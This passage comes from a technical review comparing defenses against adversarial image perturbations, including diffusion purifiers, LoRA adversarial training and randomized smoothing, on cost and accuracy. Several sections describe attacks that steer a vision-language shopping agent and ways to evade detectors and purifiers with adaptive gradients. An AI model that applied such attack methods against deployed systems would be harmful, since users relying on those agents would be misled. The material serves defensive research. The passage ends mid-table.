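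The larger problem is that the comparison counts the diffusion model's stored parameters but only LoRA's trained ones. Both the diffusion model and ViT-B had to be trained, and the comparison leaves out ViT-B's training. Carlini and colleagues downloaded both their denoiser and their classifier and trained no parameters in their main experiments, so LoRA trains more parameters than their defense does.

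Internal modules need much less storage than a denoising front end. Deng and colleagues list 857 million parameters for the ImageNet system with a diffusion denoiser, 552 million of them in the denoiser. Their own system has 86.7 million parameters with ViT-B, of which the low-rank updates make up about 0.15 million, and 304.7 million with ViT-L, of which they make up about 0.39 million. At four bytes per parameter, the denoiser takes up 2.2 GB and the update to ViT-B about 0.6 MB.

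### Computation in a training step

Freezing a layer saves less computation than the parameter counts suggest. Suppose a layer computes h = Wx, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Training involves three calculations of roughly equal cost:

- Wx, the layer's output;
- Wᵀg, the gradient that the trainer passes down to the layer below;
- gxᵀ, the gradient for the layer's own weights.

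If W is frozen, training can skip the weight gradient, gxᵀ, but it still needs the input gradient, Wᵀg, whenever a component before W is being trained, whether that is a LoRA module in an earlier layer or a denoiser in front of the model.

The table gives the approximate compute per training step. F is one forward pass through the classifier, D is one through a denoiser, and A is one through a separate adapter network. Each step of a PGD attack needs a forward pass and a gradient with respect to the pixels, so it takes two passes through every network it attacks.

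| Trained part | One update | Ten PGD steps before the update |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, pixel loss | 3D | Not needed |
| Denoiser, classifier's loss | 3D + 2F | 20D + 20F |
| LoRA in every layer | 2F | 20F |
| Separate adapter, added after the frozen layers | F + 3A | 20F + 20A |
| Whole classifier | 3F | 20F |

Of these, only a denoiser trained on pixel error can be trained without the classifier. A loss on the classifier's output adds 2F to each update because it requires a forward pass and a gradient computation through the whole classifier.

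The convolutional adapter of Deng and colleagues joins the frozen model just before the final layer. Its training gradient passes through that layer and the adapter but not through the frozen layers, which only run forward. This saves computation when training uses random noise. Adversarial training loses most of that saving because an attack on the complete system also needs gradients through the frozen layers. Wu and colleagues avoided this extra computation by attacking internal features, but their defense failed against adaptive attacks.

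With ten attack steps, full fine-tuning takes about 23F of computation per batch and LoRA takes about 22F. LoRA therefore saves only about 4% of the computation in adversarial training, compared with roughly a third in noise training.

### Measured time and memory

Adversarial training with LoRA can even take longer than full fine-tuning. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reports these measurements for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, using one RTX 4090 graphics card:

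| Method | Trained parameters | Peak memory | Time per step | Time for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2M | 6.55 GiB | 1.118 s | 4.9 hours |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.7M | 6.13 GiB | 1.629 s | 7.1 hours |
| SAFT | 3.1M | 5.58 GiB | 1.114 s | 4.8 hours |

LoRA took 46% longer per step, although its matrices add only about 5.5% to the multiplications in a forward pass. Much of the delay probably comes from many small matrix operations, which use a graphics card inefficiently. Adding BA to W0 before each attack could avoid some of this delay, since the weights don't change while PGD searches for a perturbation. Training needs the separate matrices only for the update that follows.

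SAFT, which trains a selected 5% of the weights in certain layers, saves memory but no computation. The backward pass still calculates the gradient for every weight, and the trainer then discards most of the results. The selected weights are scattered through the matrices, so ordinary hardware can't skip the others efficiently. Wang and colleagues suggest selecting whole rows or attention heads instead, but they did not test this.

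Even the memory saving from LoRA is modest for a model of this size. At four bytes each, the weights, their gradients and one momentum value per weight take up about 0.95 GiB, or a seventh of peak memory in full fine-tuning. Most of the rest is activations, the intermediate results stored for the backward pass. LoRA also needs activations throughout the model, and it adds some of its own.

Freezing weights saves more memory in larger models. Wang and colleagues estimate the saving in optimizer memory as at least

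4kN(1 − ρ) bytes

where N is the number of parameters, ρ is the share that the defender trains, and k is the number of values that the optimizer stores per parameter. The common Adam optimizer stores two. With Adam, the saving would be 2.18 GiB for ViT-L and 4.54 GiB for the still larger ViT-H.

### Computation per prediction

After training, the defender can replace W0 with the single matrix W0 + BA. The merged model has the same shape and number of operations as the original, so LoRA adds no computation when the model runs. However, that copy of the weights then serves only the robust version. A defender who wants to switch between versions quickly can keep B and A separate, which adds less than 0.1% to the multiplications at rank 2 and about 5.5% at rank 32.

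Some variants can't be merged exactly. The normalization in LNLoRA depends on each input, and bottleneck adapters contain a nonlinearity, so no single matrix can replace either.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computation training and running a network take, because networks differ in how many times they use each weight. ViT-B/16 turns a 224 × 224 image into 197 tokens, one for each of 196 patches and one for the class. It uses each of the 85 million weights in its 12 layers once per token, which takes 16.7 billion multiplications. Attention and the patch embedding bring the total to about 17.6 billion.

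DnCNN uses its weights far more often. It is a stack of 17 convolutional layers that keep the image at full size, so each convolution weight takes part in a multiplication at all 50,176 pixel positions. The calculated costs are:

| Addition to ViT-B/16 | Parameters | Extra multiplications per image | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, merged | 0.081M | None | 0% |
| Adapters | 3.39M | 0.7 billion | 4% |
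| 100 prompt tokens per layer | 0.929M | 9.4 billion | 54% |
| DnCNN denoiser | 0.558M | 27.9 billion | 159% |

The smallest denoiser in Fu and Wang's comparison has less than 1% as many parameters as the classifier it protects, but it needs more computation than the classifier to process an ImageNet photo. On a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, it needs only 0.6 billion multiplications, far fewer than a ViT-B/16 needs to process an enlarged copy of the image.

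The figure for prompts applies if the model processes them like any other tokens. Because Fu and Wang insert new prompts at every layer and use the same ones for every image, a defender could calculate the prompts' keys and values (the quantities that attention reads from each token) once and store them. This would reduce the extra computation to about 2%.

### Purifiers that run for many steps

A diffusion purifier runs its full network at every denoising step. Lin and colleagues measured this overhead in November 2026 for an agent that reads web pages and photographs. They used H100 graphics cards and the 552-million-parameter diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues had also used for ImageNet. One of the purifiers, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds more noise to the parts of the image that the agent's model responds to most strongly. The official version, DC-200, evaluates the diffusion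 model 200 times, and DC-4 evaluates it four times.

One draw (one random purification of one image) took 63.70 seconds with DC-200 and 1.41 seconds with DC-4 on photographs containing text, and 45.57 and 1.05 seconds on web pages. Four evaluations take over a second because the diffusion model accepts only 256 × 256 images. Lin and colleagues therefore cut each input into overlapping tiles of that size, and a 960 × 540 page needs 15.

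The agent also bases each decision on several draws. If the draws run one after another, the times for a web page are:

| Purifier | Seconds per draw | Draws per decision | Seconds per decision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-200 | 45.57 | 4 | 182 |
| DC-4 | 1.05 | 4 | 4.2 |
| SSNI | 12.35 | 10 | 124 |
| DiffCAP | 0.57 | 8 | 4.6 |

SSNI denoises in only two steps here, so it probably spends most of its 12 seconds estimating how much noise to add to each tile. For photographs with text, Lin and colleagues used four draws with DC-200 and 20 with DC-4, because these numbers gave the best clean accuracy they found for each. A decision then takes 255 seconds with DC-200 and 28 with DC-4, so DC-4 is about 9 times as fast per decision, although it is 45 times as fast per draw. The agent's own model must also process every purified image, so with DC-4 it runs 20 times instead of once.

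Other purifiers also get most of their speedup from taking fewer steps. *NADD*, from January 2026, reports times for one ImageNet image on an H100. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds with 100 steps, and a purifier by Lee and Kim that repeats the process eight times took 46.98 seconds. The paper's own method took 1.08 seconds with 29 steps, or about 0.04 seconds per step, which is close to DiffPure's time per step.

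### Distilling a purifier into one or a few steps

A defender can also train a diffusion model to skip most of its steps. The standard method is consistency distillation. A diffusion model follows a path from a noisy image z_t to a clean one, and a consistency model f learns to jump from any point on that path straight to its end:

f(z_t, t) = f(z_t′, t′) for any two times t and t′ on the same path

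To teach this, the trainer uses the original diffusion model to move a noisy image a short way along its path, then penalizes any difference between the new model's predictions from the image before and after the move. After enough training, one jump can replace dozens of steps, and a few jumps may give a slightly better image.

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025) adapted this method to purification in *DBLP*. They started with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works on a compressed version of the image. They added adversarial perturbations to the noisy training images and trained the model to recover the clean ones. They report that purifying an ImageNet image takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with about 0.8 seconds for OSCP, another distilled purifier from 2025, and about 53 seconds for DiffPure.

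That last figure is 13 times the 4.13 seconds in *NADD* for the same method. The hardware or settings must have been very different, so the ratio of 53 to 0.2 is not a reliable measure of the speedup. DBLP was about four times as fast as OSCP, which is a closer comparison because it is also distilled.

The shorter running time requires training that DiffPure does not need. Huang and colleagues made 20,000 updates with four images each. They computed the perturbations with 100 PGD steps per update against a ResNet-50, which amounts to 2 million attack steps on batches of four. Each step needs a gradient through the classifier and the decoder that turns the compressed picture back into pixels.

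Huang and colleagues used LoRA for the distillation, so they trained only a small fraction of the purifier's weights. A purifier can therefore have the advantage of a low trained-parameter count, as modules inside the classifier do. This count doesn't indicate how much computation the purifier needs at run time, because the whole purifier still has to process every input.

### The cost of a certificate

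Randomized smoothing multiplies the computation needed at inference by the number of noisy copies. With 10,000 copies, ViT-B/16 needs 176 trillion multiplications. Including the accompanying additions, the total is about 350 trillion operations, which take 3.5 seconds on a card that sustains 100 trillion per second. A merged LoRA update does not change this total.

In the agent study, DC-200 makes 196 more evaluations than DC-4 on each of a web page's 15 tiles, or 2,940 more in total, and takes 44.5 seconds longer. One evaluation of the 552-million-parameter denoiser on one tile therefore takes about 0.015 seconds. Denoising 10,000 copies once each would take about 150 seconds, some 40 times as long as classifying them. The exact ratio depends on the hardware, but it is large enough that denoising clearly accounts for most of the running time.

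Carlini and colleagues report that their complete ImageNet system takes "1.5 seconds per image" on an A100 graphics card with batches of 32. A certificate takes more than four hours if this is the time for each noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a batch. The second reading fits the later measurements much better, since it gives 0.047 seconds per copy on an older card and with a much larger classifier than ViT-B.

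The CIFAR-10 version used a smaller diffusion model and processed 825 copies per second, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes two minutes. Certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level takes about 14 days on one card, which helps explain why researchers often report certified accuracy on only 500 or 1,000 images.

One-step denoising greatly reduces the running time of smoothing. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic 35-pass method on CIFAR-10. With the ImageNet model, that method would raise the estimated denoising time per certificate from two and a half minutes to almost an hour and a half. Distillation offers little benefit here, because ordinary denoised smoothing already evaluates the diffusion model only once per noisy copy.

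A system that adapts the classifier behind the denoiser still has to store and run the denoiser. Jang and colleagues train only about 1% of their ImageNet classifier's parameters, but their system stores roughly 640 million parameters and runs the diffusion denoiser on every noisy copy of the input. The denoiser also has to run during training to produce the images the classifier trains on.

Fu and Wang's black-box version runs its front end once per picture, before the noise is added, which avoids the multiplication but does not give a valid certificate for the original picture. A valid certificate would require adding the noise first, and the customer would then have to calculate a new pattern for each noisy copy. The encoder that produces the pattern is a mid-sized vision transformer, so this would roughly double the computation for a classifier like ViT-B.

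## Accuracy lost on clean inputs and robustness gained for it

A defense usually causes some mistakes on clean inputs, meaning those nobody has attacked. In most deployments the great majority of inputs are clean, so a few points of clean accuracy may matter more to users than many points of robust accuracy. Denoisers and adversarially trained updates lose clean accuracy for different reasons, but with both, the defender can choose how much to give up. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

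### What a denoiser removes

A denoiser cannot reliably distinguish a faint perturbation from faint detail, so it removes some of both from every image. In diffusion purification, the noise level determines how much of each the purifier removes.

Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off with their shopping agent by purifying pages at five fixed noise levels, where 0 means no noise and 1 is the most the diffusion model can handle. They used 200 clean pages and 60 pages with grey-box attacks at 64/255:

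| Noise level | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy under grey-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 33 points. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 more than doubled the loss in clean accuracy without improving accuracy under attack.

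Other purifiers also have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness. In *PurSAMERE* (2026), stronger purification on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 85.7% and raised robust accuracy from 48.2% to 69.1%. The paper measured robust accuracy under BPDA, an attack that can make a defense look much more robust than it is, so the true gain may be smaller.

Pulling the denoised image back towards the input helps preserve detail, but it can also restore the attack because the input contains the perturbation. *NADD* pulls the image towards a point a short random distance from the input and stops pulling before denoising ends. When the pull continued to the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero. Stopping it earlier made the system more robust but lowered clean accuracy.

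### What adversarial training gives up

An adversarially trained update changes which features the model relies on and leaves the image unchanged. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, ICCV 2025) explains this with a simple model from Tsipras and colleagues.

Suppose images fall into two classes, +1 and −1. One feature of each image matches the class 90% of the time, and small pixel changes do not affect it. Each image also has 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.0233 times the class plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The average therefore has the correct sign 99% of the time, and ordinary training favours it over the first feature.

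An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.0466 towards the wrong class moves the average from 0.0233 to −0.0233. Accuracy falls from 99% to 1%, although each shift is tiny compared with the feature's natural variation. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary so that the classifier ignores the weak features and uses the strong one. Accuracy is then 90% with or without the attack. Better training would not recover the 9 points lost on clean inputs, because they came from the features that the attacker exploits.

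### Switching the defense off

A defender could avoid losing accuracy on clean inputs by applying the defense only to suspicious ones. Skipping the denoiser restores the frozen model's original answer exactly. Skipping a low-rank update does too, as long as the defender has stored BA separately from W0. With smoothing, the defender has to turn the noise and the update on or off together, because the noise-trained LoRA of Fu and Wang had only 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet images without noise.

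An image's source is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to purify it if an attacker cannot fake the source. For example, a shop could purify photos uploaded by sellers and leave its own graphics alone. However, Lin and colleagues found that this avoids very little of the loss in clean performance when the agent's decision depends on the sellers' photos. Purifying only the product photos lowered clean performance about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else lowered it by 0.8 points.

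Photographs containing text showed the same overlap between the pixels that most need protection and those where purification does the most harm. An attack confined to the letters succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for an attack on an equal area elsewhere, and purifying the parts with text accounted for essentially all of the accuracy lost on clean images.

The other option is a detector that inspects each input. Let s(x) be its score and τ its threshold, so that the system returns F(x) when s(x) is below τ and F(D(x)) otherwise. If the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of clean images, a purifier with a clean cost of 10 points would cost only about half a point on average. But an attacker can now aim to fool F while avoiding detection, by looking for a perturbation that maximizes

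L(F(x + δ), y) − λ · max( 0, s(x + δ) − τ )

The second term penalizes any score above the threshold. If the detector is a neural network, PGD can run through it as it runs through a denoiser. An adversarial input that scores below the threshold bypasses the denoiser, so the system is no more robust to it than the frozen model is.

Detectors can also fail against attackers who don't know about them. SSNI, the purifier that estimates how much noise each input needs, is a milder version of the same idea. On the attacked photos, Lin and colleagues' smooth, low-frequency perturbations raised SSNI's estimated noise level only about 1% above its level on clean photos. Accuracy under grey-box attack was 56.7% with SSNI and 75.0% with a fixed noise level that had the same clean accuracy. On a separate set of 273 pages, the fixed level led by 18 points.

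DiffCAP monitors the image's features to determine when to stop adding noise. None of the five versions tested exceeded 35%. The mask that controls where DC-4 adds more noise made no clear difference either.

Using the classifier itself as the guide is risky for the same reason. *NADD* warns that if the attack has already fooled the classifier, its predictions will steer the purifier further towards the wrong class.

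### The clean cost of purifying an agent's input

Lin and colleagues give the most detailed measurements of how much a front end lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Besides the shopping pages, they tested the Qwen3-VL-8B agent on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. DC's official version shrinks each input to the diffusion model's 256 × 256 pixels, and they compared this with processing the full-size input in tiles.

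They also varied how the agent combined its draws. In the table, "average" means the average accuracy of separate draws, and "vote" means the most common answer:

| Purifier on TextVQA | Draws | Clean cost, 250 questions | Clean cost, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4, shrunk input | Vote of 8 | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| DC-200, full size | Average of 4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| DC-4, full size | Average of 4 | 10.8 | Not given |
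| DC-4, full size | Vote of 20 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| SSNI, full size | Vote of 10 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| DiffCAP, full size | Vote of 8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Shrinking the image makes small text unreadable before any noise is added. Resizing explains only part of the difference between the 35.7-point and 4.0-point losses, because the full-size version also used more votes. Voting is much of the reason the full-size loss was so small, since a typical single draw lost 10.8 points.

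The comparison is better controlled on the shopping pages because both versions combined four draws in the same way. Shrinking the page lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, while tiling it lowered accuracy by 3.0. Squeezing the whole 960 × 540 page into the square shrinks a 176 × 176 product photo to about 47 × 83 pixels.

The accuracy loss on TextVQA is not small for every model. Lin and colleagues report that the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 58.8 points with the shrunk input, 32.3 more than with DC-4 at full size, which implies a loss of 26.5 points even without shrinking. On shopping pages, the older model lost only 2.5 points with DC-4.

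### Robustness at the same clean cost

A defender willing to lose 3 points of clean accuracy could use something much simpler than a diffusion model. Lin and colleagues therefore compared DC-4 with JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels per colour, and plain Gaussian noise. To match the defences on clean accuracy, they gave each simpler one the setting that lost the most clean accuracy without exceeding DC-4's loss of 3.0 points.

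The attacks were designed to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur on the way to the agent. Accuracy was 85.0% with DC-4 and at most 40.0% with the simpler methods. On the older Qwen model, the figures were 78.3% and 28.3%.

The matching is only approximate, because the 95% interval for DC-4's loss of accuracy on clean inputs runs from −0.3 to 6.5 points. But even if the simpler methods are allowed to lose 6.5 points, none of the tested settings exceeds 48.3%. Very strong JPEG compression, at quality 10, reached 68.3% but lost 7.5 points on clean inputs.

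These tests were grey-box, so the results can depend on how well the attacker guesses the defense. On TextVQA at 8/255, JPEG compression at quality 20 gave 66.9% accuracy against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. Adding an attack prepared for qualities of 10 to 95 lowered this to 57.1%.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that attacks optimized through one diffusion purifier also worked against others. An attacker who suspects that a system uses a private diffusion purifier can therefore develop attacks on a public one, so the grey-box figure will overstate the protection.

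### What survives an adaptive attack

Lin and colleagues next attacked the shopping agent through the defense. For the diffusion purifiers, they used exact gradients through every denoising step and averaged over two noise draws per iteration. The attack ran for 60 iterations on each page and tried both ordinary and low-frequency perturbations. They counted the worst result, including the original grey-box attack:

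| Defense | Clean cost (points) | Grey-box accuracy | Adaptive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 with more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion at fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

DC-4 lost 30 points but still beat JPEG by 49. Its advantage over simple image processing therefore does not depend on secrecy, at least under this attack.

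Adding more noise to DC-4 lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. It raised accuracy by 23 points under the adaptive attack but by less than 2 under the grey-box attack, so a grey-box test alone would have made the extra noise seem hardly worth the loss in clean accuracy.

These figures are upper bounds, and the checks on the attack leave room for doubt. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack for longer on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%, so the shorter attack had stopped too early. With DC-4, accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95%. But both starting figures are far above those for all 60 pages, which suggests that the check used easier pages or only some of the perturbations. The check is therefore weak evidence for the 57.5%, and Lin and colleagues report no such check for the version with more noise.

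In another check on ten pages, they raised the budget to 128/255, half the full brightness range. Accuracy was still 30% with DC-4 and 35% with the fixed level. A stronger attack might lower these figures too.

### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues conducted the broadest study of the trade-off for internal updates. It covers fine-tuning without adversarial training, so it measures how robustness changes as a model adapts to a task rather than how well an update defends the model.

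They fine-tuned a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k in seven ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, bottleneck adapters, linear probing, BitFit, Compacter and (IA)³. Linear probing changes only the final layer, and BitFit changes only the biases, the constants added within each layer. Compacter is an adapter that builds its matrices from smaller ones, and (IA)³ multiplies internal values by learned factors.

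The models were tested repeatedly during training with 15-step PGD at 1/255. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for most methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. This fits the idea that a model first adapts features it already has and later picks up fragile ones that add the last few points of accuracy.

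To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted each saved model's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy. They discarded any model that scored lower than another on both, then measured the area under the remaining points. A model that was perfect on both would give an area of 1.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | BitFit | LoRA | Adapter | Compacter | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
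| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

LoRA had a better trade-off than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets. BitFit had the best trade-off on the two CIFAR datasets, and Compacter had the best on the other three. On Caltech-256, Compacter's area is 24% above the average. The abstract gives 57.5% for Caltech-256, but that is the figure for Stanford Dogs.

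Li and colleagues suggest that updating the attention layers balances accuracy and robustness better on harder tasks. But location can't explain why the ordinary adapter has an area of 0.21 on Caltech-256 and Compacter 0.34, since both are inserted in the same places. The difference may come from the number of trainable weights.

They also argue theoretically that updating more weights makes a classifier depend on more fragile features. The derivation treats the updated features as additional, independent evidence. In their model, updating every weight doubles it, which leaves every prediction unchanged, so the conclusion does not follow.

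All of these models are very fragile by the standards of adversarial training. A robust accuracy of 10% to 25% at 1/255 would probably fall to almost nothing at 8/255. A few hundred more training steps on clean images can remove much of the little robustness a model has, even when most of its weights stay frozen.

### The clean cost of adversarially trained LoRA

Ghiasvand and colleagues measured the loss caused by adversarial training itself. Their rank-2 updates to CLIP have a setting that works rather like a purifier's noise level: the number of times the trainer strengthens the perturbation before each update. The ImageNet results below are for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, under the PGD attack with a budget of 2 described earlier:

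| Perturbation steps per update | Clean, 16 images per class | PGD, 16 images | Clean, 1 image per class | PGD, 1 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 73.4% | 5.5% | 70.2% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 72.0% | 30.2% | 56.0% | 17.1% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 48.7% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| 6 | 71.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 57.6% | 42.9% | 22.4% |

With 16 images per class, two steps raised robustness by 43 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Going from two steps to ten raised robustness by another 9 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. With one image per class, the tradeoff was poor at every setting, and ten steps lowered clean accuracy by 27 points while raising robustness by 18. A single image probably contains too little information for the trainer to find features that are both useful and stable.

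The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the task. With 16 images per class and ten steps, clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, while accuracy under PGD rose from 31% to 92%. Similarity between classes cannot fully explain the size of the loss, because clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on Food-101, where many dishes look alike.

Clean accuracy drops more with larger perturbation budgets. In the CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255 described earlier, adversarially trained LoRA and SAFT each lowered ViT-B's clean accuracy by roughly 10 to 20 points. Diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 often lose only about 5 points. However, these figures come from different backbones and training recipes, and the purified systems may be less robust.

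### Published tables of purifiers and adversarial training

Outside certification, it is hard to find a study that adds each defense separately to the same frozen backbone and attacks both complete systems in the same way. *MANI-Pure* (2025) comes fairly close, testing purifiers in front of two versions of CLIP under adaptive attacks. It reports higher robust accuracy than adversarially trained baselines, including recent leaders on RobustBench. But the RobustBench models are separately trained, complete classifiers, not adapters for CLIP.

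More often, papers compare a purifier in front of an ordinary WideResNet with an adversarially trained WideResNet of the same size. The table below has CIFAR-10 results for WRN-28-10 at 8/255. The first three rows come from *NADD* and the last two from *AMRM-Pure*:

| Defense | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
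| NADD purifier | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial training, a million extra images | 91.1% | Not given | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuned AMRM-Pure purifier | 93.1% | 62.1% | 75.8% |

Which defense is more robust depends on the attack. Adversarial training scores 6.5 points higher than the NADD purifier under PGD but 7.7 points lower under AutoAttack. As shown earlier, AutoAttack can be the weaker test of a diffusion purifier. *AMRM-Pure* acknowledges this but still uses AutoAttack for the comparison with adversarial training.

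Since every robust accuracy is an upper bound, the lowest figure in each row is the most informative. By that measure, adversarial training leads the NADD purifier by about 4 points and the AMRM-Pure purifier by about 1. The purifiers are 2 to 3 points more accurate on clean inputs. Both papers tested their purifiers on 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so neither lead in robustness is certain.

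Reported robust accuracy for the same purifier varies between papers. For DiffPure with the larger WRN-70-16, *NADD* lists 51.1% under PGD and *AMRM-Pure* lists 42.2%, probably because the latter's attack uses more accurate gradients. The gap is wider for L2 attacks, at 83.0% and 60.8%, because *NADD* uses a budget of 0.5 and *AMRM-Pure* uses a budget of 1.

On ImageNet, the purifier's clean advantage is larger. *NADD* reports 76.2% clean accuracy, compared with at most 67.4% for four adversarially trained models, and a lead of 44.2% to 39.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The robust lead, unlike the clean advantage, depends on the quality of the attack. When Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure using exact gradients, its ImageNet accuracy fell by almost half, and a similar test might reverse NADD's lead.

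The adversarially trained networks in these tables had all their weights changed, and none of the rows is for an internal adapter. Low-rank updates often give less robustness than training all the weights. The tables are therefore better evidence for how purification compares with retraining than for how the two ways of protecting a frozen model compare.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use the same frozen weights for both methods. Researchers would put a purifier in front of one copy, train a low-rank update inside another, and evaluate both on the same images with the same perturbation budget in the same norm.

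The researchers would then adjust the two defenses until both lost the same amount of accuracy on clean images. They could change the purifier's noise level. For the update, they could change the strength of the training attack, or apply only part of the correction by using W0 + sBA with s between 0 and 1. They would need to compare the defenses at more than one level of lost accuracy, because the purifier might be better when both lose 2 points and the update when both lose 10. If the purifier combines several draws, the researchers should use the same number for clean and attacked images, and choose it before running the attack.

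In both cases, the attack would have to run through the whole system. *Keep It Real* (2025) points out that defenses often look more robust than they are when nobody has designed a strong attack specifically for them. A strong attack on a purifier would use exact gradients averaged over enough noise draws, and a strong attack on the update would run PGD and AutoAttack through the merged model. The researchers would run each attack until more steps made no difference, and would count an image as robust only if every attack failed.

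They would also need more images. With 512 images and accuracies near 60%, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 3 points, too large to tell whether the gaps in the published tables are real. With 2,000 images it would be about 1.5 points, and using the same images for both defenses would probably reduce it further. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image to attack DiffPure. At that rate, 2,000 images would take 25 days on one graphics card for each setting of the purifier, which may be why such a test is hard to find.

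## Reuse across models, tasks and updates

After a model is deployed, the provider may replace the backbone, a team may build a new task on it, attackers may find a new method, or users may start sending a different kind of image. The defender then has to find out which parts of the defense still work and which need more training.

### A grid of backbones and tasks

Consider a company with three backbones and four tasks, such as classifying images, outlining objects, writing captions and answering questions. If every backbone supports every task, the company has twelve systems to protect. The number of defenses it has to train depends mostly on where the training loss compares attacked images with clean ones:

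| Loss measured on | A front end can serve | An internal update can serve | Training runs for twelve systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Every backbone and task that uses the same kind of image | Not applicable | 1 |
| One backbone's embeddings | Every task on that backbone | Every task on that backbone | 3 |
| One task's answers | One system, and sometimes similar ones | One system | Up to 12 |

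An embedding is the list of numbers that a backbone produces to represent an image, before any task-specific layers. A ready-made diffusion purifier belongs in the first row because it was trained only on images. An internal update can't be trained on pixel error because it changes features and doesn't output an image.

A reusable front end can still perform very differently across systems. In the agent study by Lin and colleagues, the same purifier lowered accuracy on questions about text by about 4 points with Qwen3-VL and by more than 20 with its predecessor. The company would save training runs but still have to test all twelve systems.

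### A new backbone

A low-rank update for ViT-B does not fit ViT-L, because the matrices have different sizes. Even when the sizes match, the update may do harm. In the two-pixel example, the update (−2, 2) changed the weights from (3, −1) to (1, 1) and halved the attacker's effect on the score from 4ε to 2ε. Suppose the provider releases a new version with weights (−1, 3). The old update turns these into (−3, 5), which doubles the attacker's effect from 4ε to 8ε. The averaging front end still produces effective weights of (1, 1), so the attacker's effect stays at 2ε.

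The update would still work if the weights changed less. If the new weights were (3.1, −1.1), the update would turn them into (1.1, 0.9), and the attacker's effect would again be 2ε. An update may therefore keep working after a provider lightly fine-tunes the backbone, but not after the provider trains a new one.

Front ends become less portable when their training uses a classifier's outputs. Salman and colleagues tested this by training denoisers on surrogates, classifiers that stand in for the one they wanted to protect. On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained from scratch on the stability loss needed 14 surrogates to work well with an unseen ResNet-110. When they trained the denoiser on pixel error and then fine-tuned it on the stability loss, one surrogate was enough. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the pixel term mainly hurt performance with other classifiers.

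Training the denoiser without the real classifier lowered certified accuracy by varying amounts. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 41% when Salman and colleagues trained through the ResNet-110 itself and 20% when they used surrogates. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the gap was only two points, but the surrogates there were smaller networks from the same family.

Training a denoiser with a classifier can still help it protect classifiers it has never seen. On ImageNet, denoisers fine-tuned on a surrogate classifier did better than those trained only on pixels. However, fine-tuning took another 36 to 42 hours, after about 9 hours of pixel training on four graphics cards.

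*AMRM-Pure*, published in July 2026, includes a similar test for a recent purifier. The researchers attacked the purifier and a WideResNet-28-10 (WRN-28-10) together, then changed the purifier's weights to reduce the classifier's loss on the attacked images. They then placed the tuned purifier in front of two other classifiers without further training. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD with exact gradients and EOT:

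| Classifier in use | Purifier before tuning | Tuned through WRN-28-10 | Best tuned result listed |
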